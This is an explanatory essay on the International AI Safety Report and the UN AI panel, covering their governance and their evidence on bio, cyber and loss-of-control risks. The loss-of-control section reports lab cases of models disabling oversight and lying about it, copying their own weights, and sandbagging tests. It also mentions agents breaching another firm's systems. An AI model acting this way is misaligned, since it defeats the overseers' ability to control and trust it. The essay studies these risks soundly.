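# International AI Risk Reports: How They Are Made, What They Establish and Whether They Raise Concern

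## What the reports are and where they came from

International AI risk reports summarize what research has found about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Scientists write them at the request of governments. The two most important series are the *International AI Safety Report* (the Safety Report) and the reports of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel). The Safety Report grew out of a summit that the British government hosted in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and Turing Award winner, has chaired it from the start. He also co-chairs the UN Panel with the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa. The United Nations General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 experts in February 2026.

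Both groups write for policymakers but don't recommend particular policies. Besides catastrophe, they cover fraud, jobs and cyberattacks, and the UN Panel also covers farming and child safety.

### The terms

Both groups write mostly about general-purpose AI, meaning AI models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as a chatbot that also writes software and interprets photographs. The term excludes programs that do only one task, such as looking for fractures in X-rays.

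Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large-scale harm, such as misuse that kills a great many people or a loss of human control over AI. There is no agreed number of deaths or dollars at which a harm becomes a catastrophe. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" without defining "catastrophic". It said this harm could come from people misusing AI on purpose or from systems that depart from what humans intended. The governments at the summit were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. In its first report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) attributed the danger to AI capabilities improving too quickly for the methods for managing their risks to keep up.

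*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, defines loss of control more tightly, as cases where people have no dependable way to steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. The definition doesn't depend on scale, so an AI agent (a system that plans and acts towards a goal with little supervision) could meet it by evading its operators for a weekend and doing no lasting damage. An expert can therefore believe that some loss of control has already happened and still be unsure whether a catastrophic version ever will.

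A synthesis is a structured review that summarises existing research and produces no new data. Its writers judge how good the evidence is and report where researchers agree and disagree. Both the Safety Report and the UN Panel's first report are syntheses, which explains many of the strengths and limits discussed below.

### The Safety Report, 2023 to 2026

The first AI Safety Summit took place at Bletchley Park, England, on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, in which they pledged to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks from the most capable AI.

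On the second day of the summit, its chair announced how the reports would begin. According to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), Britain commissioned Bengio to lead a report and promised a secretariat to support the work. The participating countries would supply representatives for an advisory panel. The writers were to summarise the best existing research, produce no new material, make no policy or regulatory recommendations, and finish before the next summit. The principles set out three months later in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) kept the aim of an up-to-date synthesis of the scientific literature.

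The next summit was in Seoul in May 2024, which left about six months to prepare a report. An interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), was published with contributions from 75 experts. They wrote that they still disagreed on questions "minor and major", and that researchers debate how likely society is to lose control of general-purpose AI.

The first full edition followed on 29 January 2025, according to the UK government's page for the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in time for a summit in Paris that February. By then there were 96 contributors. The edition was already slightly out of date, because the writers had stopped work on 5 December 2024 and, before publication, OpenAI released test results for a new model, o3, that were well above any earlier model's on several hard tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio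 (2025) added a note at the front of *International AI Safety Report* asking readers to bear in mind, when reading the risk assessments, that AI had become more capable since the writers finished.

Such a note had become necessary within eight weeks, and the team began publishing more often. Bengio wrote in a foreword dated October 2025 that the field moves too quickly for one publication a year to keep pace, so the team would publish shorter Key Updates between full editions. *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) came out on 15 October 2025 and covered new capabilities and their implications for several risks. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) came out on 25 November and covered technical safeguards and how companies and governments manage risk.

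The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026, shortly before a summit in India. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) drew on over 100 experts and deliberately narrowed the scope. They covered only "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of what general-purpose AI can do, and dropped the earlier edition's treatment of bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright. One reason they gave was that other bodies, including the UN Panel, were taking up the broader questions. They also used new research from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Forecasting Research Institute to present specific scenarios and forecasts. This goes a little beyond a synthesis of existing research, although these two outside organisations did the new work.

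The stated purpose of the 2026 edition was to help with what it calls the evidence dilemma. Officials who act before the evidence on a risk is firm may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for firm evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The UN Panel's first report describes the same dilemma, with more stress on the danger of acting too late.

### The UN Panel

The limits of the British-led report help explain why there are two series. By August 2024, the British-led effort had produced its interim report and the UN was moving towards its own process. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024), a think tank, wrote that the British-led report had achieved a lot in a short time, but that its founders had given it a narrow scope, a limited set of stakeholders and a short first mandate that was about to run out. Twenty-eight countries and the EU had launched it,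 without most of the world's governments.

At the UN's Summit of the Future in 2024, member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology that included a commitment to create a scientific panel on AI. The General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by resolution on 26 August 2025, and in February 2026 it appointed the 40 members the Secretary-General had recommended. They come from every region, and from countries ranging in size from India to Saint Kitts and Nevis. The panel is to write an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, plus thematic briefs, which are short assessments of a single fast-moving issue. Its mandate covers only the non-military domain, so it excludes AI in weapons.

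The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first annual report, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026, less than a week before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its findings cover seven domains, from the science of AI to culture and individual autonomy. The next annual report is meant to inform a second dialogue in New York in May 2027.

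The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026, as heads of government gathered in New York for the General Assembly. The brief is about an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The Panel gave no estimate of how likely severe loss of control is, or when it might happen.

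Several people besides Bengio have been involved in both the Safety Report and the UN Panel. The UN Panel's members include Balaraman Ravindran, who was India's nominee to advise on the 2025 Safety Report; Hoda Heidari, who helped write it; and Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, who were senior advisers to it. Amandeep Gill, the UN official who coordinates the UN Panel's secretariat, was the UN's nominee on the Safety Report. This overlap isn't improper, and it would be hard to avoid in a field this young. But when the two bodies agree, the second isn't a fully independent confirmation of the first, because some of the same experts have reviewed much of the same research for both.

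### What "government-backed" means

Journalists and advocates often call all of these documents "government-backed". The phrase covers three quite different arrangements.

The British government commissioned the Safety Report and supplies most of its secretariat, but independent writers are responsible for the text. For the 2026 edition, over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of the Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts. The United States had a nominee in 2024 and 2025 but is missing from the 2026 list.

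States can also appoint the authors, as the General Assembly did with the UN Panel. This gives the experts, as a group, a standing that no single government could confer, and they have it before they write anything.

A government agency can also test AI systems and publish what it finds. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) does this in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on the institute's own tests. Public employees produce new data, and their employer is responsible for it. This arrangement is easy to confuse with the first because AISI also hosts the Safety Report's secretariat. AISI's page for the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* has a link to the trends report at the top.

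In the first two cases, backing does not mean that any government endorses the findings. The 2025 Safety Report states that it does not represent the views of the Chair, any individual contributor or any government that supported it, even though the same disclaimer gives the Chair ultimate responsibility for the text. Since the Second Key Update, the documents have stated only that they do not "necessarily" represent those views. The UN Panel's members serve in a personal capacity, and the UN does not review or approve their findings. The members describe their first report as a broad consensus, in which no member has to endorse every point, and say that it represents the views of neither the United Nations nor any government.

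Governments that back the Safety Report have agreed that someone should gather the evidence, that the people doing it are suitable, and that officials should read the result. They have not endorsed its findings, though its presentation can suggest that they have. The British Crown owns the copyright, and ministers sign forewords. In the 2026 edition, the British minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, called the report an essential tool for policymakers, and India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote that safety and security remain critical priorities. A minister can write that sincerely and still reject half the chapter on loss of control. A headline such as "thirty governments warn of AI catastrophe" would be wrong about every edition so far. The nearest thing to a joint warning from governments is a single sentence on catastrophic harm in the Bletchley Declaration, which they agreed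 before the first report existed.

### Concern and salience

People who hope these reports will matter are often thinking of public opinion, which includes two things that pollsters measure with different questions. Concern is how worried people say they are about AI in surveys. Salience is how readily they name AI as an important issue unprompted. For example, a woman asked to name the biggest problems facing her country might answer rents and hospital waiting lists, then say she is "very" worried about AI when the interviewer later asks about it. Her concern is high, but AI has almost no salience for her, and she may never mention it to a politician or let it affect her vote.

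How much people think about AI and how much they worry about it can change separately. A month of heavy news coverage might make people think about AI more without making them more worried. Or they might grow more worried over several years but still leave AI off their list of top concerns because the cost of living is more pressing.

A report could also change policy without moving either. The Bletchley mandate was to inform policy-making, and the UN Panel wrote its first report for a meeting of governments. If an official borrowed a definition from the Safety Report for a draft law, or a small country's delegation arrived in Geneva better briefed because of the UN Panel, that would be the kind of effect the sponsors wanted, but opinion polls would not detect it.

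It is also just as easy to credit a report with a rise in concern that something else caused. Every full report so far has come out in the days or weeks before a large international meeting on AI, when ministers are giving speeches and newspapers are running features anyway. The September 2026 brief appeared during the UN's busiest week of the year and concerned an incident that was alarming in its own right. If worry about AI rose in any of those periods, the report was only one of several possible causes. Showing that it raised concern would require evidence of what would have happened without it, not just evidence that concern rose after it was published.

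This raises two questions. The first is what scientists can establish, by reviewing other people's research, about a catastrophe that has not happened. The second is whether publishing their findings with governments' support changes what the public worries about, what the press covers or what governments do.

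## Who drafts, reviews and signs off the reports

No government has a formal right to change the text of the Safety Report or of anything the UN Panel publishes. Yoshua Bengio makes the final decisions on the Safety Report's text. The UN Panel's 40 members decide on their text together, though the resolution that created the Panel has no rule for settling disagreements. Governments have influence in other ways, by nominating reviewers, appointing members and paying for staff. The procedural documents are the best guide to the limits of that influence and to how much a reader can infer from phrases like "over 100 experts" or "broad consensus".

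### From scope to print

The UK government published short rules for the Safety Report in February 2024. They give the Chair final authority over the report's scope, the membership of the writing group, and the content, including the final wording. Other people advise him, but he doesn't need their agreement. The rules covered only the interim report and the first full edition, and they called for a review before any further report. The process that Bengio and colleagues describe in the 2026 edition is much the same.

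Work on that edition began with a planning phase from February to July 2025. Daniel Privitera and Sören Mindermann, the lead writer and scientific lead of the previous edition, advised Bengio on it. The biggest decision was to narrow the scope to emerging risks. The team consulted widely first, but under the 2024 rules such decisions belong to the Chair.

The Chair also picks the writers. The 2026 team had over 30 people, with Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl as lead writers. They came mostly from universities, think tanks and research groups, and none listed a large AI developer as an employer. Outside specialists read the early drafts. The writers then put together a single draft and sent it to the Expert Advisory Panel, a group of senior advisers, and organisations from industry and civil society. The writers and the Chair consider the comments and use them "where appropriate". The 2024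 rules don't require them to publish the comments or explain why they rejected any.

Of these readers, governments choose only the Expert Advisory Panel. A "government nominee" might not work for a government. In July 2025 the panel's listed members included the chief technology officer of Sony, for Japan, and a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, for China, alongside a lawyer from the US Department of Commerce and several ministry officials. Bengio chairs the panel's meetings, and there should be at least two per report. Members gave "technical feedback only" on the 2026 edition. They are also supposed to promote the findings in their own countries, which is awkward because they have to recommend to governments a report they reviewed on those governments' behalf.

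The Chair appoints the senior advisers. The 2026 edition had 24, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Daron Acemoglu.

The role of companies has changed the most. Bengio kept private-sector representatives out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest. He invited companies to submit evidence for the next edition, reasoning that they had driven most of the recent advances and done some of the risk research the report cites. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed the 2025 edition, and OpenAI joined them in 2026. The 2026 acknowledgements list 18 industry reviewers and about 30 from civil society. Company review probably reduces technical mistakes. But the firms whose products the report assesses now see it before the public does, and readers can't tell what changes they asked for or which ones were made.

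The secretariat consists of nine people at Britain's AI Security Institute and five at Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. The press release for the 2026 edition, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, calls the British role "operational support", which understates what the 2024 rules allow. Under those rules, the secretariat advises the Chair on which writers to recruit, collects the panel's comments, coordinates the resulting edits, and advises on making the text suitable for policymakers. These powers don't let British officials overrule scientists, but anyone who sorts several hundred comments by importance can still affect the draft, and most of the secretariat works for the government that commissioned the report.

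### When reviewers disagree

Under the 2024 rules, the Chair and the secretariat first try to bring the panel's members to a consensus. If members still disagree after meeting, the Chair decides the point. The panel then receives a near-final version of the report, and any member who still objects can have the objection noted in a footnote or appendix. Writers and senior advisers do not have this right.

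Only one person, Ireland's nominee Ciarán Seoighe, recorded concerns in the interim report. Seoighe found its tone "excessively negative" and thought readers might conclude that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers might then take less notice. In a second note, Seoighe asked for later editions to cover the effects of generative AI on education and democracy, and to discuss human rights assessments, whose absence Seoighe called "a significant omission".

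Neither full edition has a section for differing views. The Chair's note on o3 in the 2025 edition contains no dissent either, though Bengio admits in it that he, like many other experts, had until recently thought one of o3's results was out of reach. The note is evidence of the Chair's power, because he wrote this late addition in the first person and footnotes to the key findings refer readers to it.

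Both editions describe disputes among researchers, for example over whether loss of control is implausible or likely, but neither has a section for reviewers' objections to the report itself. The panel may have been content, the writers may have met objections by editing the text, or nominees may have seen little point in a note. Seoighe's requests give some reason to doubt that everyone was content. The 2026 edition dropped bias and privacy, which moved it further from the rights questions Seoighe had raised. Ireland still had a nominee that year, but the edition has no appendix recording an objection.

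### How the UN Panel works

No individual has the final say on the UN Panel, so its membership matters more. In the panel's founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the UN General Assembly told the Secretary-General to hold an open call and recommend 40 people. The call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, it drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, or about 65 for every place. Secretary-General António Guterres told reporters that two UN agencies, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO, had reviewed the candidates with the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, the Philippine newspaper the Inquirer reported.

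The resolution allows the Panel no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation and no UN employees. It also calls for a balance of regions and sexes, and the Panel has 19 women and 21 men. The UN has published these criteria but has given only a general account of how the reviewers chose the 40 members from 2,600 names. The United States complained about "the nontransparent way" the Panel was chosen. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* records that Ukraine, which supported the Panel, raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert whom Russia had nominated. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke counted four members whose main jobs are at big American technology firms. Oweke had negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries before joining the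 Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank.

Members serve in a personal capacity and have the legal status of "experts on mission" for the UN. Each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had little time to write its first report. It first met on 3 March 2026, elected Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs, and delivered the *Preliminary Report* about three months later, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The panel describes no round of outside review like the Safety Report's, and presents the document as a foundation for wider consultation with external experts. The September brief on AI agents came out even faster. The panel released it as an "advance unedited version", which in UN usage usually means that the organisation's editors haven't finished with a document,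 not that scientists haven't checked it. Still, Oweke warned in June that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports.

UN staff helped with the text. Three people from the United Nations University provided editing and drafting support, and nine rapporteurs came from UN bodies including UNESCO and the human rights office. To protect the Panel's independence, the drafters answer to the Panel on content and to their university only on administrative matters. The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the secretariat. According to Oweke, this arrangement is not quite what governments intended. UN agencies compete for AI mandates and shrinking donations, so the negotiators wanted to limit the UN to administration and logistics and were unwilling to give this office the secretariat.

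Most of the Panel's money comes from outside donors. The UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support the Panel "within existing resources" and encouraged outside donors to help as long as their contributions were public. The *Preliminary Report* names the donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation. The Panel's secretariat wrote that the Panel could not have done its job without them. The resolution also invites donations from the private sector and does not exclude AI companies.

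The resolution does not specify how the members sign off a report. In their disclaimer, the members claim "broad consensus" and "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" ("unilateral" is presumably a slip for "unanimous"), but they give no threshold. That description could cover a passage that 25 members support as well as one that 39 support, and a reader could not tell which was which.

### Letting governments approve the text

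The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, gives governments much more power. They help define the questions, review the drafts, and approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Approval requires consensus, so a delegation that objects to a sentence can hold it up until everyone accepts the wording. Scientists still assess the evidence and draft the reports. A full cycle takes six to seven years. Oweke notes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

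While the UN was negotiating the AI panel, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), written for an Oxford research centre, proposed a compromise. A committee of 15 to 20 experts with no direct ties to industry or government would draft a report every year, using material from working groups. A council of 40 elected states would then review it. The experts' wording would stand unless a two-thirds majority voted to change it, though any state could add a footnote of dissent. If the council could not approve the report by consensus, approval would also take a two-thirds majority.

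Morse and colleagues proposed a council of 40 states. If all of them voted, 27 could rewrite a passage over the experts' objections, and 14 could block the report. Under a consensus rule, a single state could block it. Morse and colleagues argued that the IPCC's method was impractical for a body reporting every year, and that an AI panel would cover a wider range of subjects than other scientific panels do. The General Assembly rejected the council and chose a panel of 40 experts with no body of states above them. In an insider's account of the debate before that decision, Oweke writes that developing countries wanted governments to keep a loose link to the Panel for administrative guidance, while richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence.

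| | Who has the last word on the text | What an objector can do | Time for one report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Report | The Chair | Panel members can add a note | Roughly six months to a year |
| UN Panel | The 40 members | No procedure in the resolution | Three months for the first, then yearly |
| IPCC | Governments, by consensus, for the policymaker summary | Hold up approval of a line | Six to seven years |
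| Oxford proposal | Two-thirds of a council of 40 states | Any state can add a footnote | One year |

If the governments at Bletchley had chosen the IPCC's timetable in November 2023, their first report would be due in late 2029 or 2030. Bengio's team produced a report in six months, and he could add a page about a new model in the weeks before publication because he didn't need 30 governments to agree to it. The UN Panel gave up outside review to work even faster.

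No state can weaken a finding in the Safety Report, but the report's independence depends heavily on one person's judgement and on one government's willingness to keep paying for the secretariat. The UN Panel has 40 authors, so it depends less on any individual. Governments can't edit its text either, but its members know that the General Assembly may decide in its 2027–28 session whether the Panel continues under its present terms. Under the IPCC's rules, governments can bargain over the summary. The Oxford proposal would protect scientists from one stubborn state but expose them to a large majority, which can also be wrong about science.

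The IPCC's method probably secures the strongest commitment from governments. A minister whose delegation agreed to every line of a summary will find it hard to dismiss that summary later. No government has made a comparable commitment to the Safety Report. When the United States had no nominee for the 2026 edition, the team published without one. Under the IPCC's rules, a dispute with a major power could have held up the summary. But the United States could also leave with few consequences, because it had never had to approve the text. Morse and colleagues expected that support from states would give an AI report more publicity and more effect on policy. That is plausible, but they were predicting the effects of a body that didn't exist yet.

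### Is the UN Panel as independent as its name?

A week after the *Preliminary Report* came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They argued that the Panel had asked for trust without showing why it deserved it, but stressed that they had no evidence of capture and did not doubt the members' integrity. They criticised the Panel's reliance on developers' data and its ranking of risks. On procedure, they wrote that the public couldn't see the members' individual interests, that it was unclear whether states could filter the text, and that the Panel had smoothed over disagreements it was supposed to record.

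The charge about states is the weakest, at least under the formal rules. Tucker and colleagues asked whether governments might filter the Panel's findings as they do the IPCC's summary, and whether the Panel sets its own agenda. The resolution contains no approval step. According to the United Nations, the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", and members can write thematic briefs on topics of their choosing. The *Preliminary Report* has a short section on scientific independence, which includes the promise not to take instructions, so the critics overstated their case when they claimed that none of the documents address the subject.

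Informal influence is harder to rule out. Governments appointed the members, three governments are donors, and the dates of UN meetings determine when the annual report is due. Tucker and colleagues proposed pooling the donations so that nobody could connect one country's money to a particular output. They also proposed a firewall between the scientists and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own policy aims. The drafters' separate reporting line provides a small part of that separation. The funding disclosure still lists only the donors' names, without amounts or conditions.

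The critics are largely right about individual interests. The resolution requires candidates to disclose all financial, professional and personal conflicts when they are nominated, and to keep doing so after appointment. But it doesn't require anyone to publish the disclosures, and it has no rule on when a member must step back from a topic. Someone inside the UN may therefore know what shares a member holds while readers of the report do not. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable public database, whereas the IPCC keeps them confidential but has a standing committee to review them. Tucker and colleagues wanted the UN Panel to publish full declarations and have such a committee.

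In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. The article appeared four days after the Panel published its brief on an incident at OpenAI. It exposed a weakness in the disclosure system, because members disclose their interests privately and the public learned about these ties from a newspaper. The ties don't show that anyone softened or sharpened a finding, and the brief was critical of OpenAI.

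The complaint that disagreement is smoothed over is also valid, although Tucker and colleagues overstated it slightly. They quoted the disclaimer as "no member endorses every point", but the actual wording is that no member "is expected to endorse every single point", which is milder and fairly ordinary for a committee of 40. Still, the members describe their mandate as documenting scientific disagreements as well as consensus, and they have published no threshold for consensus or procedure for minority views. Oweke foresaw this problem. Governments couldn't agree on detailed rules, so they passed a vague resolution and left the co-chairs and vice-chairs to write the rules. The Safety Report is better designed on this point. Seoighe's notes take up less than a page, but readers of the interim report can learn from them that one government's nominee found it too gloomy.

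The Safety Report does less well at disclosing contributors' interests. Its 2024 rules call for transparency about "the interests of those contributing", but the front matter of both full editions has no itemised declarations. It lists only names and affiliations, with an occasional remark, such as that Pascale Fung had served as a senior adviser before joining Meta.

The critics had connections of their own, which they and their publisher disclosed. Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, and *Tech Policy Press*, which published the article, has received grants from the Omidyar Network. Readers can consider these connections when weighing the critics' argument, and the critics were asking the Panel to make roughly the same thing possible.

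### One chair, two bodies

Bengio has much more power as Chair of the Safety Report than as co-chair of the UN Panel. He can settle any dispute over the Safety Report's wording. On the Panel, he is one of 40 members. The other members elected him co-chair alongside Ressa, whose main concerns include press freedom and the integrity of information. The resolution gives the co-chairs no final say over the text, but they can still shape it in practice because they run the meetings and, according to Oweke, have to work out the Panel's procedures with the vice-chairs.

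Having one person in both roles helps because a chair who knows both programmes can divide the subject sensibly between them. Morse and colleagues had wanted a formal connection, with Britain's AI Security Institute as vice-chair of a UN working group on capabilities and risks, so that the two reports could develop in harmony. Instead, the connection is largely personal and may not outlast Bengio's three-year term. No document sets out how he should handle a conflict between the two roles. He is also co-president of LawZero, an AI safety organisation, so he has a professional stake in a subject that both bodies report on.

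The drawback is that each body is less useful as a check on the other. Their disagreements may therefore be more informative than their agreements, and they already differ slightly on what counts as a loss of control. The 2026 Safety Report defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". The UN Panel's definition has no condition about regaining control, so an incident that operators eventually contained could meet the UN Panel's definition but not the Safety Report's.

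## What a review of the literature can establish about catastrophic risk

People make four kinds of claim about the dangers of AI: that a harm has already happened, that AI systems have a dangerous capability, that a severe outcome is possible, or that a severe outcome has a particular probability. Each needs different evidence. Investigators can establish from server logs that a gang used a chatbot to write ransomware, and testers can show in a laboratory that a model finds flaws in software. To show that a disaster is possible, it's enough to describe a believable chain of events that ends in one. A probability is much harder to establish, because it requires either a record of similar cases, which doesn't exist for AI catastrophes, or the judgement of people whose past forecasts have proved reliable.

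A literature review works well for assessing harms and capabilities, and it can also set out the reasoning about what is possible. But neither the 2026 Safety Report nor the UN Panel's *Preliminary Report* gives a probability for any catastrophe. The Safety Report defines risk in its glossary as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, so by its own definition it hasn't measured catastrophic risk, though it does describe what could go wrong and how far AI has come towards being able to cause it.

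The reports acknowledge that the evidence is uneven. They describe it as robust for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, but they rely on modelling, controlled laboratory studies and theory for dangers that depend on future capabilities.

### Biological misuse

The main worry about biology is that AI could help someone with little training make a weapon. Bengio and colleagues concluded that general-purpose AI can provide detailed information relevant to biological and chemical weapons, but that how much this adds to the danger is very uncertain. Some experts point out that a novice would still have to obtain equipment and controlled materials and carry out difficult procedures.

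Part of the evidence comes from question-and-answer tests. In one, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of domain experts at working out why virology protocols went wrong. This is impressive because people usually learn to do this through laboratory work, but the test measured how well the model answers questions and did not involve growing a virus.

Uplift studies test more directly whether AI would help someone make a weapon. Researchers give one group an AI model and another group only the internet, then compare how well they do. Laws and treaties prevent anyone from running such a study on an actual weapon, so participants do harmless tasks that require similar skills, such as culturing low-risk bacteria. The results conflict. In one recent study, which comes from Anthropic's documentation of its own models, models without safeguards gave substantial help with stand-in tasks for acquiring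 a bioweapon. Earlier studies found small effects or none, and most of those effects weren't statistically significant, but the samples were small and AI has improved since. Another study, funded in part by an industry consortium called the Frontier Model Forum, had no results available when the 2026 edition went to press.

Specialised biological design tools are a further concern. Researchers have used a biological AI model to generate a significantly modified virus from scratch, the first time anyone has designed a whole genome with generative AI. The virus infects bacteria, not people. A survey of 375 biological AI tools found that only 3% had any safeguards.

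Journalists are most likely to misreport the finding about company decisions. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons, which is different from finding that they would. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, it said its tests had not found definitive evidence that the model had reached the relevant threshold. OpenAI called its own safeguards precautionary. These decisions are good evidence that the companies took the possibility seriously, but only weak evidence about how much a novice could do.

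Five months later, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI listed biological and chemical misuse among the subjects on which it could not yet draw confident conclusions. It accepted that AI is gradually lowering the expertise an attacker needs, but wrote that scientists poorly understand how large the danger is and under what conditions it could lead to a deliberately created pandemic. Military programmes fall outside its mandate, so it didn't consider what a state might do.

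### Cyberattack

Of the three risks, only cyberattacks have plenty of real harm documented in the literature. Bengio and colleagues found strong evidence that criminals and state-sponsored groups use AI in their operations. In November 2025, one developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work in an intrusion, with people stepping in only for critical decisions.

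It's less clear how much difference AI has made. Recorded attacks have increased, but the cause could be AI, better detection, or something unrelated. Bengio and colleagues judged AI very likely to have contributed to the growth in phishing and deepfakes. They thought other factors probably mattered more for stolen data and the development of new attacks.

The evidence on capabilities is also strong, but the executive summary omits an important qualification from one of the best-known figures. According to the summary, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities "present in real software" during a competition. The cyberattack chapter explains that the organisers had planted vulnerabilities in real software, and that one system found 77% of those, along with some that nobody had planted. Nobody knows how many unplanted vulnerabilities the software contained, so the share of all vulnerabilities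 that the system found is unknown. A minister who read only the summary would overestimate what the study showed.

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack from start to finish in the real world. AI agents lost track of what they were doing and couldn't recover from simple errors. By July, the UN Panel had more alarming results to draw on. Anthropic's Mythos model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let a remote attacker crash a machine with two malformed packets of data. Firefox's developers fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025, and 423 in April 2026 with help from advanced models. The best score on a standard test of agents' ability to reproduce known vulnerabilities rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year.

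These results make severe damage easier to imagine, but they don't show that it will happen. An attacker who wanted to shut down a country's hospitals would have to find flaws, exploit them on many different systems and do lasting damage before defenders could respond. The Firefox developers used the same capability to fix their browser. Neither group of experts claims to know whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

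### Loss of control

Bengio and colleagues concluded that current AI systems lack the capabilities that a severe loss of control would require. They also reported that experts disagree about whether future systems will have those capabilities. Some think human extinction is plausible, while others think AI will never be capable enough or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

The review divides the risk of losing control of AI into three conditions. AI systems would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a deployment that gave them the opportunity, such as access to cloud computing or a power grid. Separating the conditions is helpful because the evidence is much better for some than for others.

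Laboratory experiments provide most of the evidence on ability. In one, researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight system and later made false statements about it. In another, a model copied what it had been told were its code and weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to a new server. Models have also scored lower than usual on capability tests after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions. But the models usually failed in basic ways or got caught. They also could not reliably complete other steps needed to spread on their own, such as passing the identity checks required to rent computers.

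The experiments are less informative about tendencies. An instruction to succeed at all costs encourages misconduct, so results obtained with one can't be used to estimate how often a model would misbehave while, say, reconciling a company's invoices. Still, ordinary users write careless instructions too, and some of the experiments used milder prompting. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour during a test is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

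As for opportunity, there is little to measure yet. It depends on decisions that companies and governments haven't made.

The UN Panel used stronger language, writing that the danger of losing control "grows significantly" as AI agents gain autonomy and that existing oversight can't manage it adequately. It added that there are no scientific guarantees that agents will follow instructions, and that cases in which they don't are accumulating. Science guarantees very little, but Bengio and colleagues note that other safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, and nobody can yet provide comparable assurance for AI.

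The UN Panel did not base its wording on a large body of new research into loss of control. Its main paragraph on the subject has no references. For the claim that models lie and cheat to avoid shutdown, the Panel cites a review article from 2024. For the evidence dilemma, it cites the 2026 Safety Report, which its bibliography lists twice. The Panel and the Safety Report therefore share some evidence as well as some experts. The stronger evidence came later, from an incident that summer and from government tests.

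The table below sets out what the two reports support.

| | A harm has occurred | A capability exists | A severe outcome is possible | It has a given probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | Neither report describes an AI-assisted attack | Yes for advice and troubleshooting; mixed evidence on practical help to novices | Supported by argument; developers could not rule out helping novices | No estimate |
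| Cyberattack | Yes, though AI's contribution to the total damage is uncertain | Yes, and improving quickly | Supported by argument and by flaws found in critical software | No estimate |
| Loss of control | Not in the severe sense | Early signs, mostly in laboratories | Supported by argument; experts disagree | No estimate |

### Scenarios and forecasts

The uncertainty in the 2026 edition partly reflects its choice of subjects. Bengio and colleagues narrowed its scope to emerging risks, both to avoid overlap with other bodies and because, they wrote, the evidence dilemma is most acute where scientific understanding is thinnest. That is a sensible use of experts' time, but it means that the edition isn't a representative sample of what researchers know about AI. It also doesn't establish that the risks it covers are bigger than bias or loss of privacy, which it leaves out.

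To make the uncertainty more useful to officials, the team included four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, each with a historical comparison:

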